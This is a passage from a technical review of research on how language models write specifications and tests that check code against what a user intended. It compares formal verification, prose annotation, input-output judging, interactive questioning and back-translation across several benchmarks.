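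The high score for code alone is also misleading as a measure of intent. In one problem, the first-order diamond is a single cell, and each later diamond adds every cell that shares a side with the previous one. The correct program returns the number of cells in the *n*th-order diamond, 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1. GPT-5.5 saw only the code and wrote a postcondition with the same formula, which Frama-C proved immediately. This proof shows only that the program matches a formula taken from its own code.

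When GPT-5.5 also saw the request, it wrote a specification based on the definition:

r(1) = 1, and r(n) = r(n − 1) + 4(n − 1)

To connect this with the code, Frama-C has to prove that r(*n*) equals 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1. If the formula holds for *n* − 1, then

r(n) = 2(n − 1)(n − 2) + 1 + 4(n − 1) = 2n(n − 1) + 1

The attempt failed because the automatic provers could not do this induction, which a person can do in one line. The failed specification was still the more useful one, because it would have checked the program's formula against the definition.

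### How often a faulty program gets a faithful specification

For the 903 faulty programs, the models saw the request and the code, without being told that the code was wrong. The researchers sorted the results into these classes:

| Outcome | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid ACSL | 176 | 413 | 390 |
| Proof failed, specification faithful | 235 (26.0%) | 222 (24.6%) | 219 (24.3%) |
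| Proof failed, specification wrong | 156 | 103 | 109 |
| Proof failed, class uncertain | 303 | 82 | 116 |
| Proof succeeded, specification misled | 27 | 48 | 36 |
| Proof succeeded, specification weak | 6 | 35 | 33 |

Only about a quarter of the faulty programs got a faithful specification, which the researchers call "correct". GPT-5.5 wrote far more valid ACSL than the other two models, but its share of faithful specifications was hardly higher.

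Frama-C approved 33 of the faulty programs with GPT-5.5's specifications, 27 of them because the specification was misled, meaning it copied the code's fault. The earlier sections described many weak specifications, but most of those experiments used correct code, which has no fault to copy. When the models saw faulty code, misled specifications outnumbered weak ones for all three.

Of GPT-5.4-mini's 48 misled specifications, 38 were for simple programs without loops. More complicated programs had fewer, largely because almost no proofs succeeded for them.

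The classes are approximate because the researchers assigned them mostly by running tests. They turned each specification into run-time checks and ran the faulty program on up to 40 inputs. A specification counted as faithful if the proof had failed and the checks stopped more than 40% of the runs with wrong outputs. Stopping runs with correct outputs didn't count against a specification, so an overly strict one could also be classed as faithful.

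For GPT-5.5, the rule may err more in the other direction, by missing faithful specifications. People labelled 50 of its specifications, 25 of which had failed verification. They judged 15 of those 25 faithful, while the automatic rule classified only seven as faithful and left 13 unclassified. If 15 in 25 held for all 694 of GPT-5.5's failed proofs, about 416 faulty programs, or 46%, would have had a faithful specification. Twenty-five cases are too few for a firm estimate, but they suggest that 26% is too low for this model. The counts of faithful specifications were closer for the other two models, with 14 by hand and 12 automatically for GPT-5.4-mini, and 12 and 10 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

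The finding about misled specifications is better supported. Human labellers reviewed 25 GPT-5.5 specifications that had passed verification and judged 19 misled and six weak, the same counts as the automatic rule gave.

### Reading the request first and repairing the draft

Wang and colleagues tried to get the benefits of both sources with a method called RULER. In its first stage, the model works out the preconditions and postconditions from the request alone. In the second, it sees the code as well and writes the full specification.

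The complete version also repairs the specification in up to three rounds. Frama-C reports what went wrong with the proof, and a language model acting as judge decides whether to revise the specification again. Earlier repair methods stop when the proof succeeds. RULER can also stop at a failed proof if the judge rates the specification as matching the request, because faulty code should fail a proof against a correct specification.

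These are the combined results for the three models:

| Method | Correct programs verified | Faulty programs with a faithful specification |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 277 of 1,500 (18.5%) | 676 of 2,709 (25.0%) |
| Two stages | 248 of 1,500 (16.5%) | 680 of 2,709 (25.1%) |
| Two stages with repair | 364 of 1,500 (24.3%) | 799 of 2,709 (29.5%) |

Having the model read the request first made almost no difference on its own. Repair helped more, but not equally for every model. On faulty programs, GPT-5.4-mini went from 220 faithful specifications with two stages to 291 with repair, while GPT-5.5 fell from 256 to 251. GPT-5.5's share of faithful specifications peaked after the first repair and then fell, so the judge evidently let the model keep revising some that were already good.

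A failed proof is a less reliable guide to repairing the specification when the code is wrong. In `count_above`, for example, changing "greater than *k*" to "at least *k*" would make the proof succeed but copy the bug into the specification.

RULER doesn't fully test the idea of hiding the code, because the second stage can still rewrite the postcondition with the code in view. A stricter design would keep the postcondition unchanged after the first stage and let the model add only loop invariants and other proof details. A fault in the code could then make the proof fail, but it couldn't change the postcondition the code is checked against. Wang and colleagues don't report such an experiment.

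### Describing the code in prose

A description of faulty behaviour does harm when it becomes the standard for judging the code. It can be useful if the next step compares it with the request. HoarePrompt, which Bouras, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *HoarePrompt*, introduced, works this way and needs no formal specification:

1. A language model reads the request and describes the valid inputs.
2. It goes through the code piece by piece and describes in ordinary language what must be true after each piece. If *x* is a full name before the line `x = x.split()[0]`, for example, then *x* is a first name after it.
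3. The system inserts the most important descriptions into the code as comments.
4. The model reads the request and the annotated code, and decides whether the code is correct.

For `count_above`, an accurate comment after the loop would be "`count` is the number of entries that are at least *k*". The model then has to detect that this differs from "greater than" in the request.

Loops are the hardest part to describe. HoarePrompt can ask the model to describe the program's state after each of the first three passes, and then use those descriptions as examples for the whole loop. In one program, a variable holds the smallest difference between the first element of a list and any other element. When a model described the whole loop at once, it wrongly described the variable as the smallest difference between neighbouring elements. Its description was correct after it had first described three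 passes.

The comments can make a particular bug much easier to find. In a program that finds the largest product of any sublist, a wrongly indented line updates the best result only once, after the loop has ended. Llama 3.1 70B found the bug in 50% of attempts without the comments and 100% with them. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's success rate rose from 15% to 85%.

The gain was smaller on a full benchmark of 645 solutions to contest problems from 2024, about half of them faulty. Bouras and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct programs a method accepts and the share of faulty programs it rejects. Guessing gives 0.5. Across four open models, HoarePrompt scored 0.58 to 0.63, compared with 0.54 to 0.59 for a simple prompt to think step by step. It also used 64 times as much text on average.

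Another method in the comparison had the models write tests from the request and accepted a program only if it passed them all. It scored about 0.52 because it rejected over 90% of the programs, including most of the correct ones. In 58% of the errors the researchers examined, the model had understood the task but miscalculated the expected output, which can cause a false alarm even when the model never sees the code.

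With HoarePrompt, the model sees the code both when it writes the descriptions and when it gives the verdict, so the code can still influence the result. The model wrongly accepted some programs because the code looked so much like the request, even though the comments contradicted the request.

### Judging only inputs and outputs

*Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* (Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) presents TRAILS, a system that hides the code from the model that gives the verdict. TRAILS uses the request to list three scenarios that the program should handle, generates up to three distinct inputs for each, and runs the program on them. For each input, a language model is given the request, the input and the program's output, and judges whether the output is right. TRAILS accepts the program if the model approves at least a set share of the outputs (80% in the best overall setting).

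For `count_above`, the model might see the array [5], a *k* of 5 and the output 1. It would have to notice that no entry is greater than 5, but it wouldn't see the code's `>=`, which might suggest that an entry equal to 5 counts. The model also doesn't have to produce the expected output from scratch, and needing to do so was the main weakness of the generated tests.

In one example from the study, a program reports whether Alice or Bob wins a coin game. For one input it printed "Bob", although Alice moves first and should win. A model that saw the code followed its logic and approved it, but the model found the contradiction when given only the rules, the input and the output.

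Tambon and Papadakis compared the methods using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely the verdicts match the truth. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than guessing.

| Benchmark | Model | TRAILS | HoarePrompt | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen3-Coder | 0.661 | 0.605 | 0.612 |
| LiveCodeBench | Devstral Small | 0.508 | 0.357 | 0.463 |
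| LiveCodeBench | Olmo 3.1 | 0.606 | 0.355 | 0.464 |
| Bouras and colleagues' problems | Qwen3-Coder | 0.246 | 0.223 | 0.186 |
| Bouras and colleagues' problems | Devstral Small | 0.261 | 0.223 | 0.212 |
| Bouras and colleagues' problems | Olmo 3.1 | 0.431 | 0.269 | 0.332 |

TRAILS did best in all six comparisons but used 12 to 22 times as much text as the step-by-step prompt. HoarePrompt did worse than the step-by-step prompt in four of the six. The margins for TRAILS are probably a little inflated, because the researchers chose the 80% threshold after seeing results on the same benchmarks.

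It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from hiding the code. TRAILS also runs the program, which the other two methods don't. To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to show a model the same outputs with and without the code.

TRAILS also misses faults in predictable ways. If an input crashes the program, TRAILS can't distinguish a faulty program from a bad input, so it tries to repair the input and eventually discards it. One faulty program worked when *x* was no greater than *y* and called itself endlessly otherwise. TRAILS discarded every input that exposed the fault, then accepted the program based on the rest. In another case, the fault affected only substrings that didn't start at the beginning of a word, and the model seldom came up with that scenario.

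### Training a model to specify the intent of faulty code

Developers can train a model not to copy the code's faults instead of hiding the code from it. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* takes this approach with SpecCoder, which trains models to insert assertions at several points inside a program.

One example program merges overlapping intervals. It should first sort them by starting point, but it sorts them by end point. Given [10, 20] and [1, 100], it leaves them in that order and returns [10, 100] instead of [1, 100]. If an assertion after the sorting step checks that the starting points are in order, it fails immediately and shows where the program went wrong.

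To create training data, a teacher model annotates a correct program, and the system keeps the annotations only if the assertions hold in every test and reject at least 90% of the relevant mutants. It then inserts the same assertions into mutants of the program. The training data therefore includes many faulty programs whose target annotations describe the intended behaviour. DeepSeek-R1 did the opposite by default in the palindrome example.

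Training made the assertions much better at detecting faults. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the share of assertions that held on correct programs rose from 63% to 81%, and the average share of mutants rejected rose from 26% to 68%. These measurements used correct programs as input, so they don't show how often the trained model is misled by a fault in the code it is annotating.

A second experiment comes closer, because the models had to judge both correct solutions and faulty ones that people had submitted. Given the assertions and any violations as evidence, the 32B model reached a balanced accuracy of 0.733, compared with 0.727 for HoarePrompt and 0.693 for a plain question. The difference from HoarePrompt is too small to matter, but SpecCoder used about one forty-fifth as much text. SpecCoder's evidence also includes the results of running the assertions, which the plain question doesn't include.

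### Is direct judgement better than formal checking?

Wang and colleagues compared their formal method with HoarePrompt. With GPT-5.5, HoarePrompt had a balanced accuracy of 0.91, accepting 87.5% of the correct programs and 6.4% of the faulty ones. Formal specifications from a single attempt scored 0.26, far worse than guessing.

Most of that gap below 0.5 comes from the scoring. The paper gives the formal method a false-positive rate of 0.74, which would normally mean that it accepted 74% of the faulty programs. But Frama-C accepted only 33 of the 903. The reported figure matches a different calculation, based on the 235 faulty programs with a faithful specification:

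1 − 235/903 = 0.740

This rule counts 668 faulty programs as errors because it treats a rejection for the wrong reason the same as an acceptance. Frama-C accepted only 33 of them. It rejected another 459, but the specifications it checked them against were wrong or impossible to classify. For the remaining 176, the model had written invalid ACSL.

The two ways of scoring give these results for balanced accuracy:

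Reported rule: ½ × (126/500 + 235/903) = ½ × (0.252 + 0.260) = 0.256

Verdicts only: ½ × (126/500 + 870/903) = ½ × (0.252 + 0.963) = 0.608

In the second line, 870 is the number of faulty programs that Frama-C didn't accept. The Matthews coefficient changes from the reported −0.47 to

(126 × 870 − 33 × 374) / √(159 × 500 × 903 × 1,244) ≈ 0.33

where 374 is the number of correct programs that the method rejected, 159 is the number of programs it accepted, and 1,244 is the number it rejected.

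The reported rule measures how often a correct program passes and how often a faulty one fails for the right reason. That is a sensible test of the specifications, but it isn't a fair comparison with HoarePrompt, which gets credit for rejecting a faulty program whatever reason it gives. In the paper's description of its method, only successful verification counts as accepting a program, which is the verdicts-only rule. The HoarePrompt figures also come from 200 correct and 357 faulty programs, whereas the formal figures match the full set.

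Counting only verdicts has its own weakness, because it rewards a method for failing. Invalid ACSL and proofs that run out of time count as successful rejections if the program happens to be faulty. A tool that rejected everything would score 0.5, so 0.61 is a modest result. It varies greatly with the structure of the program, as GPT-5.5's results show:

| Program structure | Correct programs accepted | Faulty programs accepted | Balanced accuracy |
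|---|---|---|---|
| No branches or loops | 31 of 48 | 9 of 72 | 0.76 |
| Branches but no loops | 35 of 59 | 9 of 121 | 0.76 |
| Loops, none nested | 55 of 221 | 15 of 403 | 0.61 |
| Nested loops | 5 of 172 | 0 of 307 | 0.51 |

For programs with nested loops, the method accepted no faulty code and almost no correct code, so its verdicts were almost useless. For programs without loops, it did about as well as HoarePrompt with DeepSeek-V4-Pro did on programs of all kinds (0.77).

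Direct judgement is still well ahead with GPT-5.5. A successful proof was also weaker evidence of correctness than acceptance by HoarePrompt. Of the 159 programs that Frama-C accepted, 126 (79%) were correct, compared with 175 (88%) of the roughly 198 that HoarePrompt accepted. About 36% of all programs were correct in both test sets. The proofs were valid, but about a fifth of them relied on misled or weak specifications.

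The prose descriptions may not be the reason for HoarePrompt's score of 0.91, however. Wang and colleagues didn't test GPT-5.5 by simply asking it whether each program met the request. The problems also came from a public collection released in 2022, so GPT-5.5 may have been trained on many of them, although the researchers had rewritten the programs. Describing the first few passes of each loop lowered GPT-5.5's score from 0.91 to 0.71, while the same step had improved the older models' scores in Bouras and colleagues' study. Asking GPT-5.5 the simple question about problems newer than its training data would show how much of the 0.91 comes from the model itself.

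## What happens to requirements that nobody wrote down?

Suppose a user asks for "the unique elements in a list" and expects them in ascending order, but doesn't say so. A model that interprets the request correctly can still approve a program that leaves them unsorted, because the ordering requirement is in neither the request nor the code.

In *DevIntent*, Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026) measured how often models get such requirements wrong. For 49 HumanEval problems, they removed some requirements from each description and turned those requirements into hidden tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 then wrote five programs per problem from the shortened description and one visible test. For the list problem, the visible test's input was [-2, 4, 4, 6, 6] and its expected output was [-2, 4, 6], so a program could pass without sorting.

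More than 92% of the programs passed the visible test. Of those, 54.5% of Sonnet 4.6's and 63.5% of GPT-4.1's failed at least one hidden test, averaged across problems. On the list problem, every program that passed the visible test got the order wrong. Another problem, finding the prime factors of a number, had the same unstated requirement. All ten programs met it because the usual method finds the smallest factors first.

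These rates depend on which requirements the researchers removed, so they don't estimate how often ordinary requests go wrong. Some of the removed requirements were impossible to guess. For example, one description included the requirement to swap the case of each letter but omitted the requirement to reverse the text if it contained no letters.

### How much a few written rules are worth

Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, measured the effect of writing the missing rules down. One model writes a function from a short request that leaves out some edge cases, and a second model writes tests for it. In one condition, the second model sees the request and a hand-written list of about five rules, and writes one test per rule. In the other, it sees only the request and writes the same number of tests, with an instruction to cover invalid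 inputs, errors and boundary values. The first model then uses the failed tests to repair its function, and hidden tests check the final program.

On eight small Python tasks, all the final programs were correct when the tester had the rules, compared with 62% when it didn't. The gain was the same whether Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8 wrote the code, and Sonnet 4.6 was always the tester. Its tests caught all 41 faulty first drafts when it had the rules and 20 when it didn't.

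The content of the rules mattered much more than their format. On the 30 faulty drafts from the two smaller models, a tester that received the rules as a single paragraph caught 27, while one that had to plan its own list of behaviours without the rules caught two. The rules also kept faulty code from misleading the tester. With the rules, it caught all 24 faulty drafts in a further comparison, whether or not it was shown the code. Without them, it caught seven when it was not shown the code and none when it was.

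The gain disappeared on well-specified algorithm problems. On eight tasks where the algorithm was the hard part, none of the 45 programs was faulty. On 24 HumanEval problems, five models wrote 360 programs, of which 22 were faulty. The tests caught 13 of these with rules taken from the problem description and 14 without. HumanEval's descriptions already state most of what its tests check, and Haing and colleagues got their high failure rates by deleting parts of those descriptions.

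A large gain on the eight tasks is not surprising, because the rules name the cases that the request leaves out. Haeri and Ghelichi point out that the hidden tests are broader than the rules, and that on four further tasks only 61% of final programs were correct even with the rules (25% without). Still, the tester with the rules knows more about what the user wants. The experiment shows how much that knowledge helps, but someone has to supply it.

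### Can a model work out the missing rules?

Haeri and Ghelichi tested whether a model could supply the rules itself. For each of the eight tasks, they gave Sonnet 4.6 only the request and the function's signature, and asked it to write as many rules as the human list contained. They did this with and without an instruction to prioritise error and boundary conditions. Sonnet 4.6 then wrote tests from each list, and they ran the tests on 30 faulty and 18 correct programs from the main study.

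| Rules given to the tester | Faulty programs caught | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 100% | 0% |
| Derived with the plain prompt | 47% | 0% |
| Derived with the edge-case prompt | 100% | 33% |
| None | 100% | 0% |

One of the tasks is to restrict a number to a range. Here is a typical faulty program:

```python
def clamp(x, lo, hi):
    return max(lo, min(x, hi))
```

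The faulty `clamp` correctly returns 5 for `clamp(5, 0, 10)`, but it returns 10 for `clamp(5, 10, 0)`, where the bounds are reversed. The last of the four hand-written rules requires an error when the bounds are reversed, so a test based on it fails and exposes the fault. With the plain prompt, the model's fourth rule was that the function should return `lo` if `lo` equals `hi`. That rule is correct, but it doesn't expose the fault because the faulty program follows it too. None of the tests based on the derived rules caught a faulty `clamp`.

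The results were the same for a function that converts Roman numerals to numbers. The hand-written rules require an error for an empty string or an invalid character, and the faulty programs lacked such checks. Given the plain prompt, the model wrote five rules that restated the request in more detail. All five described how to read valid numerals, so no test used an invalid one.

With the edge-case prompt, the tests caught every faulty program for both tasks. But the model also had to decide what should happen in cases the request doesn't mention, and it sometimes guessed wrong. For Roman numerals, it decided that only capital letters were valid, so its test expects an error for "iv", whereas the reference program accepts lower case and returns 4. Either choice would be reasonable given the request.

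But the capital-letter rule can't explain the 33% false-alarm rate, because all the Roman-numeral programs in the experiment were faulty. The 18 correct programs came from three other tasks (comparing version numbers, finding a median and merging intervals), with six programs for each. One wrong rule for one of these tasks would be enough to reject a third of the correct programs. The figure shows that invented rules can cause false alarms, but it is a poor estimate of how often they do.

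Wrong rules can also inflate the detection rate. A program counted as caught if it failed any test, so a faulty Roman-numeral program that correctly accepted "iv" would have counted as caught even if it failed only the mistaken test.

The last row of the table is another reason for caution. Without any rules, the same tester also caught every faulty program and raised no false alarms. In the main study, Sonnet 4.6 without rules caught only 18 of the same 30 programs. The two experiments accessed the model through different services, but the paper doesn't establish why the results differ so much.

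In this experiment, the plain derived rules were worse than no rules. A likely reason is that the tester had to write exactly one test for each rule, so it could not test cases that the list omitted.

Haeri and Ghelichi estimate that a person would need to add or correct only five of the 38 rules for the eight tasks, but those five concern errors and boundaries, where the person has to know what the program should do.

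### Why more sampling soon stops helping

Asking a model several times and pooling the results might catch cases it misses by chance. Haeri and Ghelichi tried this on six tasks governed by published standards or common library conventions, such as checking ISBNs and parsing internet addresses. Three models had written 34 programs for these tasks, 29 of them faulty. The tester then wrote eight separate sets of tests for each task without seeing the rules.

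| Tests used | Faulty programs caught (of 29) |
|---|---|
| One set without the rules | 9 |
| Two sets pooled | 15 |
| Four sets pooled | 15 |
| Eight sets pooled | 15 |
| One set with the rules | 29 |

Suppose that each set had an independent 9 in 29 chance of catching each fault. The expected number caught by *k* sets would be

29 × (1 − (20/29)^k)

This gives about 15 for two sets, which matches the result, and about 27.5 for eight, which is too high because the last six sets added nothing. The tester kept trying similar cases and never thought of the other 14. Those included internet addresses with a leading zero in one of their numbers, durations without a unit, and names such as `HTTPServer`, where a run of capitals makes it harder to split the name into words.

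More sampling can correct random mistakes but not an omission that the model makes every time. Haing and colleagues found a similar pattern in code. For 45 of the 47 problems on which Sonnet 4.6 passed the visible test at least once, either all the passing programs violated the hidden requirements or none did. The same was true of 42 of 46 problems for GPT-4.1. Although five programs per problem is a small sample, it is enough to show that most violations were not occasional mistakes.

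Wrong guesses can also agree with each other. For a function that turns a positive number into a spreadsheet column name, all three sets of tests written without the rules included a check that 0 produces an error, but the reference program returns an empty string. A vote among the three sets would have confirmed the wrong expectation.

These experiments sampled repeatedly from the same model with the same prompt. A different model, or a prompt that names the relevant standard, might add cases that repeated sampling misses. Sampling can't replace asking the user about preferences that exist only in their head.

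### Listing a program's hidden assumptions

One way to involve the user is to show them the decisions the model made on their behalf. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) has a model examine a request and the resulting code, then list each decision the request didn't require, along with a realistic alternative. The user can confirm or change each decision, and the system rewrites the lines affected by any change.

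One request in the paper is to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target. GPT-4o's seven-line program returns the positions of the numbers rather than the numbers, stops at the first pair it finds, and returns an empty list if there is none. It also uses extra memory to run faster. A user might disagree with any of these choices, but nothing in the program identifies them as choices.

Wu tested the method on 180 tasks with a total of 676 reference assumptions. The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of listed assumptions that match the reference) with recall (the share of reference assumptions that the list contains):

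F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best open-model configuration, which combined the answers of two models, scored 0.816 when an entry only had to name the right kind of decision, such as how the program handles errors. The score fell to 0.66 when the entry also had to describe the actual decision. That corresponds to about a third of the entries not matching the reference and about a third of the reference assumptions missing from the list.

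The stricter score is the relevant one for a user, who can accept or reject a specific description such as "this function returns an empty list when no pair exists". "This function makes a choice about errors" is less useful because it is true of most functions. The stricter score is approximate, though, because a program determined whether two descriptions meant the same thing, and its results matched human judgement on 24 of 30 test pairs.

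Scores were lowest for decisions about security and data storage. No open-model configuration that Wu tested on its own exceeded 0.533 for security or 0.667 for storage, even with the looser matching. The benchmark contains only five security assumptions and eight storage ones, which is too few for a reliable estimate. Still, oversights in these areas can cause serious problems. In another of Wu's examples, a login system protects passwords with MD5, an outdated method, and would still pass an ordinary test of whether users can log in.

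GPT-4o drafted all the reference lists, so the scores measure how well other models agree with GPT-4o. Two developers checked the lists for 30 of the tasks, removed two entries and corrected the category of eight others, but added none. An assumption that GPT-4o overlooked could therefore be missing from the lists, and a model that found it would lose points.

Wu evaluated the lists and the resulting edits but did not test whether people who read the lists make better decisions. Students in Staats and colleagues' study often misjudged the rules that Daikon inferred, so long lists may not help much.

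### Asking about inputs on which programs disagree

TiCoder asks the user about a few concrete examples instead. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced the idea and tested it with simulated users. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) developed it further and tested it with real users.

A language model first writes several candidate programs and several tests for the same request. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate and gives each test the score

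s = min(p, f) / max(p, f)

where *p* is the number of candidates that pass and *f* the number that fail. The score is 1 if the test splits the candidates evenly and 0 if they all pass or all fail. TiCoder shows the user the test with the highest score, since either answer will then rule out many candidates.

Suppose six of ten candidates for "remove duplicates" keep one copy of each value, and the other four drop repeated values entirely. A test that expects [1, 2, 3] from [1, 2, 3] scores 0 because all ten pass. A test that expects [1, 3, 4] from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] scores 4/6, or 0.67, so TiCoder shows that test to the user. If the user approves it, TiCoder eliminates the six candidates that fail. If the user rejects it, TiCoder eliminates the four that pass. If the user answers that the result is undefined for that input, TiCoder keeps all ten.

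Fakhoury and colleagues tested the approach with 15 Python programmers, nine of them in academia. In each of three tasks, participants had to say which of five programs, if any, was correct. Four were faulty programs written by GPT-3.5, and the fifth was correct. Each participant did one task without TiCoder, one with yes-or-no questions about two tests, and one in which they had to supply the tests' expected output.

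| Method | Correct judgements | Self-reported mental load (0–100) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 40% | 45 | 328 seconds |
| Yes-or-no questions | 84% | 28 | 284 seconds |
| User supplies the output | 64% | 30 | 254 seconds |

The improvement from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, but the improvement from 40% to 64% and the differences in time were not. Each percentage comes from only about 15 judgements, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

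Participants made more mistakes when supplying a test's output than when judging one. In one task, the program had to find the smallest missing number in a sorted list, starting from 0. For [1, 2, 4, 6], the answer is 0. Everyone who saw the test with that answer approved it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3, which caused TiCoder to eliminate the correct program. Fakhoury and colleagues note that participants might also have approved 3 if TiCoder had suggested it.

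The study examined whether questions help people choose among programs when they already know what they want. The researchers gave participants the task descriptions and clarified them on request, so the study doesn't show how well TiCoder draws out preferences that users haven't thought about. They also chose tests that would eliminate one or two of the five programs, which guaranteed that a correct answer would be useful.

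In a larger experiment with four language models, the share of problems for which TiCoder's top-ranked program was correct rose by an average of about 46 percentage points within five questions. A reference program that never made a mistake answered the questions in place of a user, so the gain is an upper estimate of what real users would get.

TiCoder can ask the user about a hidden requirement only if the model generates a relevant test input and the candidate programs give different outputs for it. For `clamp(5, 10, 0)`, `max(lo, min(x, hi))` returns 10, while the equally natural `min(hi, max(lo, x))` returns 0. If both programs are candidates and a test uses this input, TiCoder can ask about the result. A user who wants an error would reject both outputs, which would eliminate every candidate and show that all of them were wrong.

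The hidden rule that text with no letters should be reversed is harder to find. Every ordinary case-swapping program returns "1234" unchanged, so all the candidates agree and a test using that input scores 0. Requirements that a model misses every time, like most of those in Haing and colleagues' experiment, are therefore also the ones TiCoder is least likely to ask the user about.

### Translating a specification back into plain language

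Back-translation helps to check a whole specification rather than a few examples. A model that has not seen the original request translates the specification into plain language, and a person or another model then compares the translation with the request. If the translating model had seen the request, it might describe what the specification was supposed to mean instead of what it does mean.

Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, built a tool that works this way. One of their examples is a request to remove the front element from an array `a` and return the result as `c`. The Dafny specification has this postcondition:

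```
ensures a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]
```

Claude Haiku 4.5 translated the specification as a guarantee that `c` contains all elements of `a` except the last one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared this sentence with the request and reported that the specification left out the element at the wrong end.

To evaluate claimcheck, Amster and colleagues collected 3,234 pairs, each containing a plain-language requirement and a formal statement. The statements were Dafny specifications and mathematical theorems in the proof languages Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. Some statements were faithful to their requirements, while in other pairs someone had deliberately altered the statement or the requirement. All 182 mismatched Dafny pairs still passed verification. About a third of the benchmark's statements were rewritten without changing their meaning, so a model can't succeed just by noticing which statements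 look edited.

The main comparison was with Sonnet 4.6 seeing the requirement and the formal statement together. The scores are balanced accuracy, which the paper calls macro recall:

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 79.7% | 81.5% | 79.6% | 84.0% |
| Direct question with hints | 83.2% | 85.3% | 83.0% | 88.9% |
| claimcheck | 87.9% | 91.3% | 88.0% | 93.1% |

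The hints list harmless rewrites and common kinds of mismatch. claimcheck's judge receives them too, so the fairest comparison is between the last two rows, where the gain is 4.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Most of that gain comes from fewer false alarms. For Lean, claimcheck detected 88.4% of the mismatches, compared with 95.9% for the direct question with hints.

Hiding the requirement from the translator helped. When Haiku 4.5 could see it, claimcheck detected 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points fewer of the mismatches. This supports the earlier concern about showing a model too much, although here the request misleads the model, while in the earlier case the faulty code did.

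The benefit nearly disappeared with the strongest judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, which scored 91.4% to 94.8% on the direct question without hints. With hints, it came within one percentage point of a version of claimcheck in which the judge also sees the formal statement. Amster and colleagues cite an earlier study of Lean statements written by models, in which back-translation had an F1 score of 0.65, compared with 0.85 for the direct question. Back-translation may therefore be most useful for weaker models, or for people who can't read formal notation.

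The benchmark's mismatches may also be easier than real ones. 92% of those in Isabelle and 83% of those in Rocq simply negate the original statement. All the specifications are short, so the results don't show how well a model could summarise the many connected conditions of a large program.

Agreement between the two texts doesn't prove that the specification is right, since the translation might be too vague to reveal a mistake, or the judge might misread it. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) tries to reduce this risk by checking the match clause by clause in both directions, with the function's signature and documentation as context. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026), a model turns the translation back into a formal statement, and the system tests whether it is equivalent to the original formal version. The paper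 treats agreement as "necessary but not sufficient". An initial misreading, such as the one in the duplicates example, can survive every later translation.

Back-translation also can't flag a requirement that is missing from both the request and the translated specification. If a user asks for a number to be kept between `lo` and `hi`, and the specification covers only cases where `lo` is no greater than `hi`, an accurate translation will match the request. The translation will mention this assumption only if the specification states it. A user who read it might realise that they want an error when `lo` is greater than `hi`, but in Amster and colleagues' experiments a model, rather than the user, compared the texts.

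## Does the method work on real repositories and with coding agents?

Most of the experiments so far tested single functions. Coding agents usually edit larger software that people already rely on, so a specification for their work has to state what should change and what should stay the same.

Call each pair of an input and one of its effects, such as a returned value or a deleted database row, an observation. Let old(*x*, *e*) and new(*x*, *e*) be effect *e* on input *x* before and after the edit, and let *C* be the set of observations that the user wants to change. The edit is right if it meets two conditions:

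Change: new(x, e) is what the user wants, for every (x, e) in C

Preservation: new(x, e) = old(x, e), for every (x, e) outside C

A small bug in Django, a Python framework for websites, illustrates both. When a program deletes a record, Django removes the row from the database and should then clear the identifier of the matching object in memory. A shortcut for records that nothing else depends on returned before that last step. The developers' fix adds one line to the shortcut:

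```python
setattr(instance, model._meta.pk.attname, None)
```

| Record deleted | Effect | Before the fix | After the fix | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without dependents | Identifier in memory | kept | cleared | change |
| Without dependents | Database row | removed | removed | preservation |
| Without dependents | Count of deleted rows | returned | same count | preservation |
| With dependents | Identifier in memory | cleared | cleared | preservation |

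A patch that cleared the identifier but no longer removed the row would meet the change condition and break the function.

Preservation is the easier condition to test, because the old program supplies the expected results. The hard part is choosing *C*. A tool that makes *C* too large will miss unwanted side effects, and one that makes it too small will report the requested change as a fault.

### What a correct specification is worth to an agent

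SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real issues from 12 Python projects, each with the developers' fix and hidden tests. The median issue has one test that failed before the fix and must pass after it, and 50 that passed before and must still pass.

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, September 2026) added formal specifications for all 500 issues. An AI agent wrote them with access to the developers' fixes and the hidden tests. It modelled only the new or changed functions and described the unchanged functions they call with axioms, which the verifier accepts without proof. A specification entered the benchmark only if the verifier could prove that a translation of the fix satisfied it, could not prove the same for the buggy version, and AI auditors found no counterexample.

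Claude Opus 4.8 then tried to resolve the issues with different kinds of help. The available verifiers were Nagini, which checks Python, and Velvet and Lean, which have their own languages. A single figure in the table means the agent had no verifier.

| What the agent had besides the issue | What counted as success | Nagini | Velvet | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Hidden tests | 85.0% | | |
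| Nothing | Hidden tests and an AI audit | 58.2% | | |
| A verifier, for its own specification | Hidden tests | 85.6% | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| A verifier, for its own specification | Hidden tests and proof | 84.0% | 85.4% | 84.6% |
| The location of the fix | Hidden tests | 88.2% | | |
| The location and a verifier, for its own specification | Hidden tests and proof | 92.0% | 91.8% | 89.6% |
| A verifier and the correct specification | Hidden tests | 96.2% | 94.0% | 95.2% |
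| A verifier and the correct specification | Hidden tests and proof | 95.0% | 94.0% | 93.6% |

Wherever a proof was required, AI judges also had to agree that the program in the proof matched the submitted patch.

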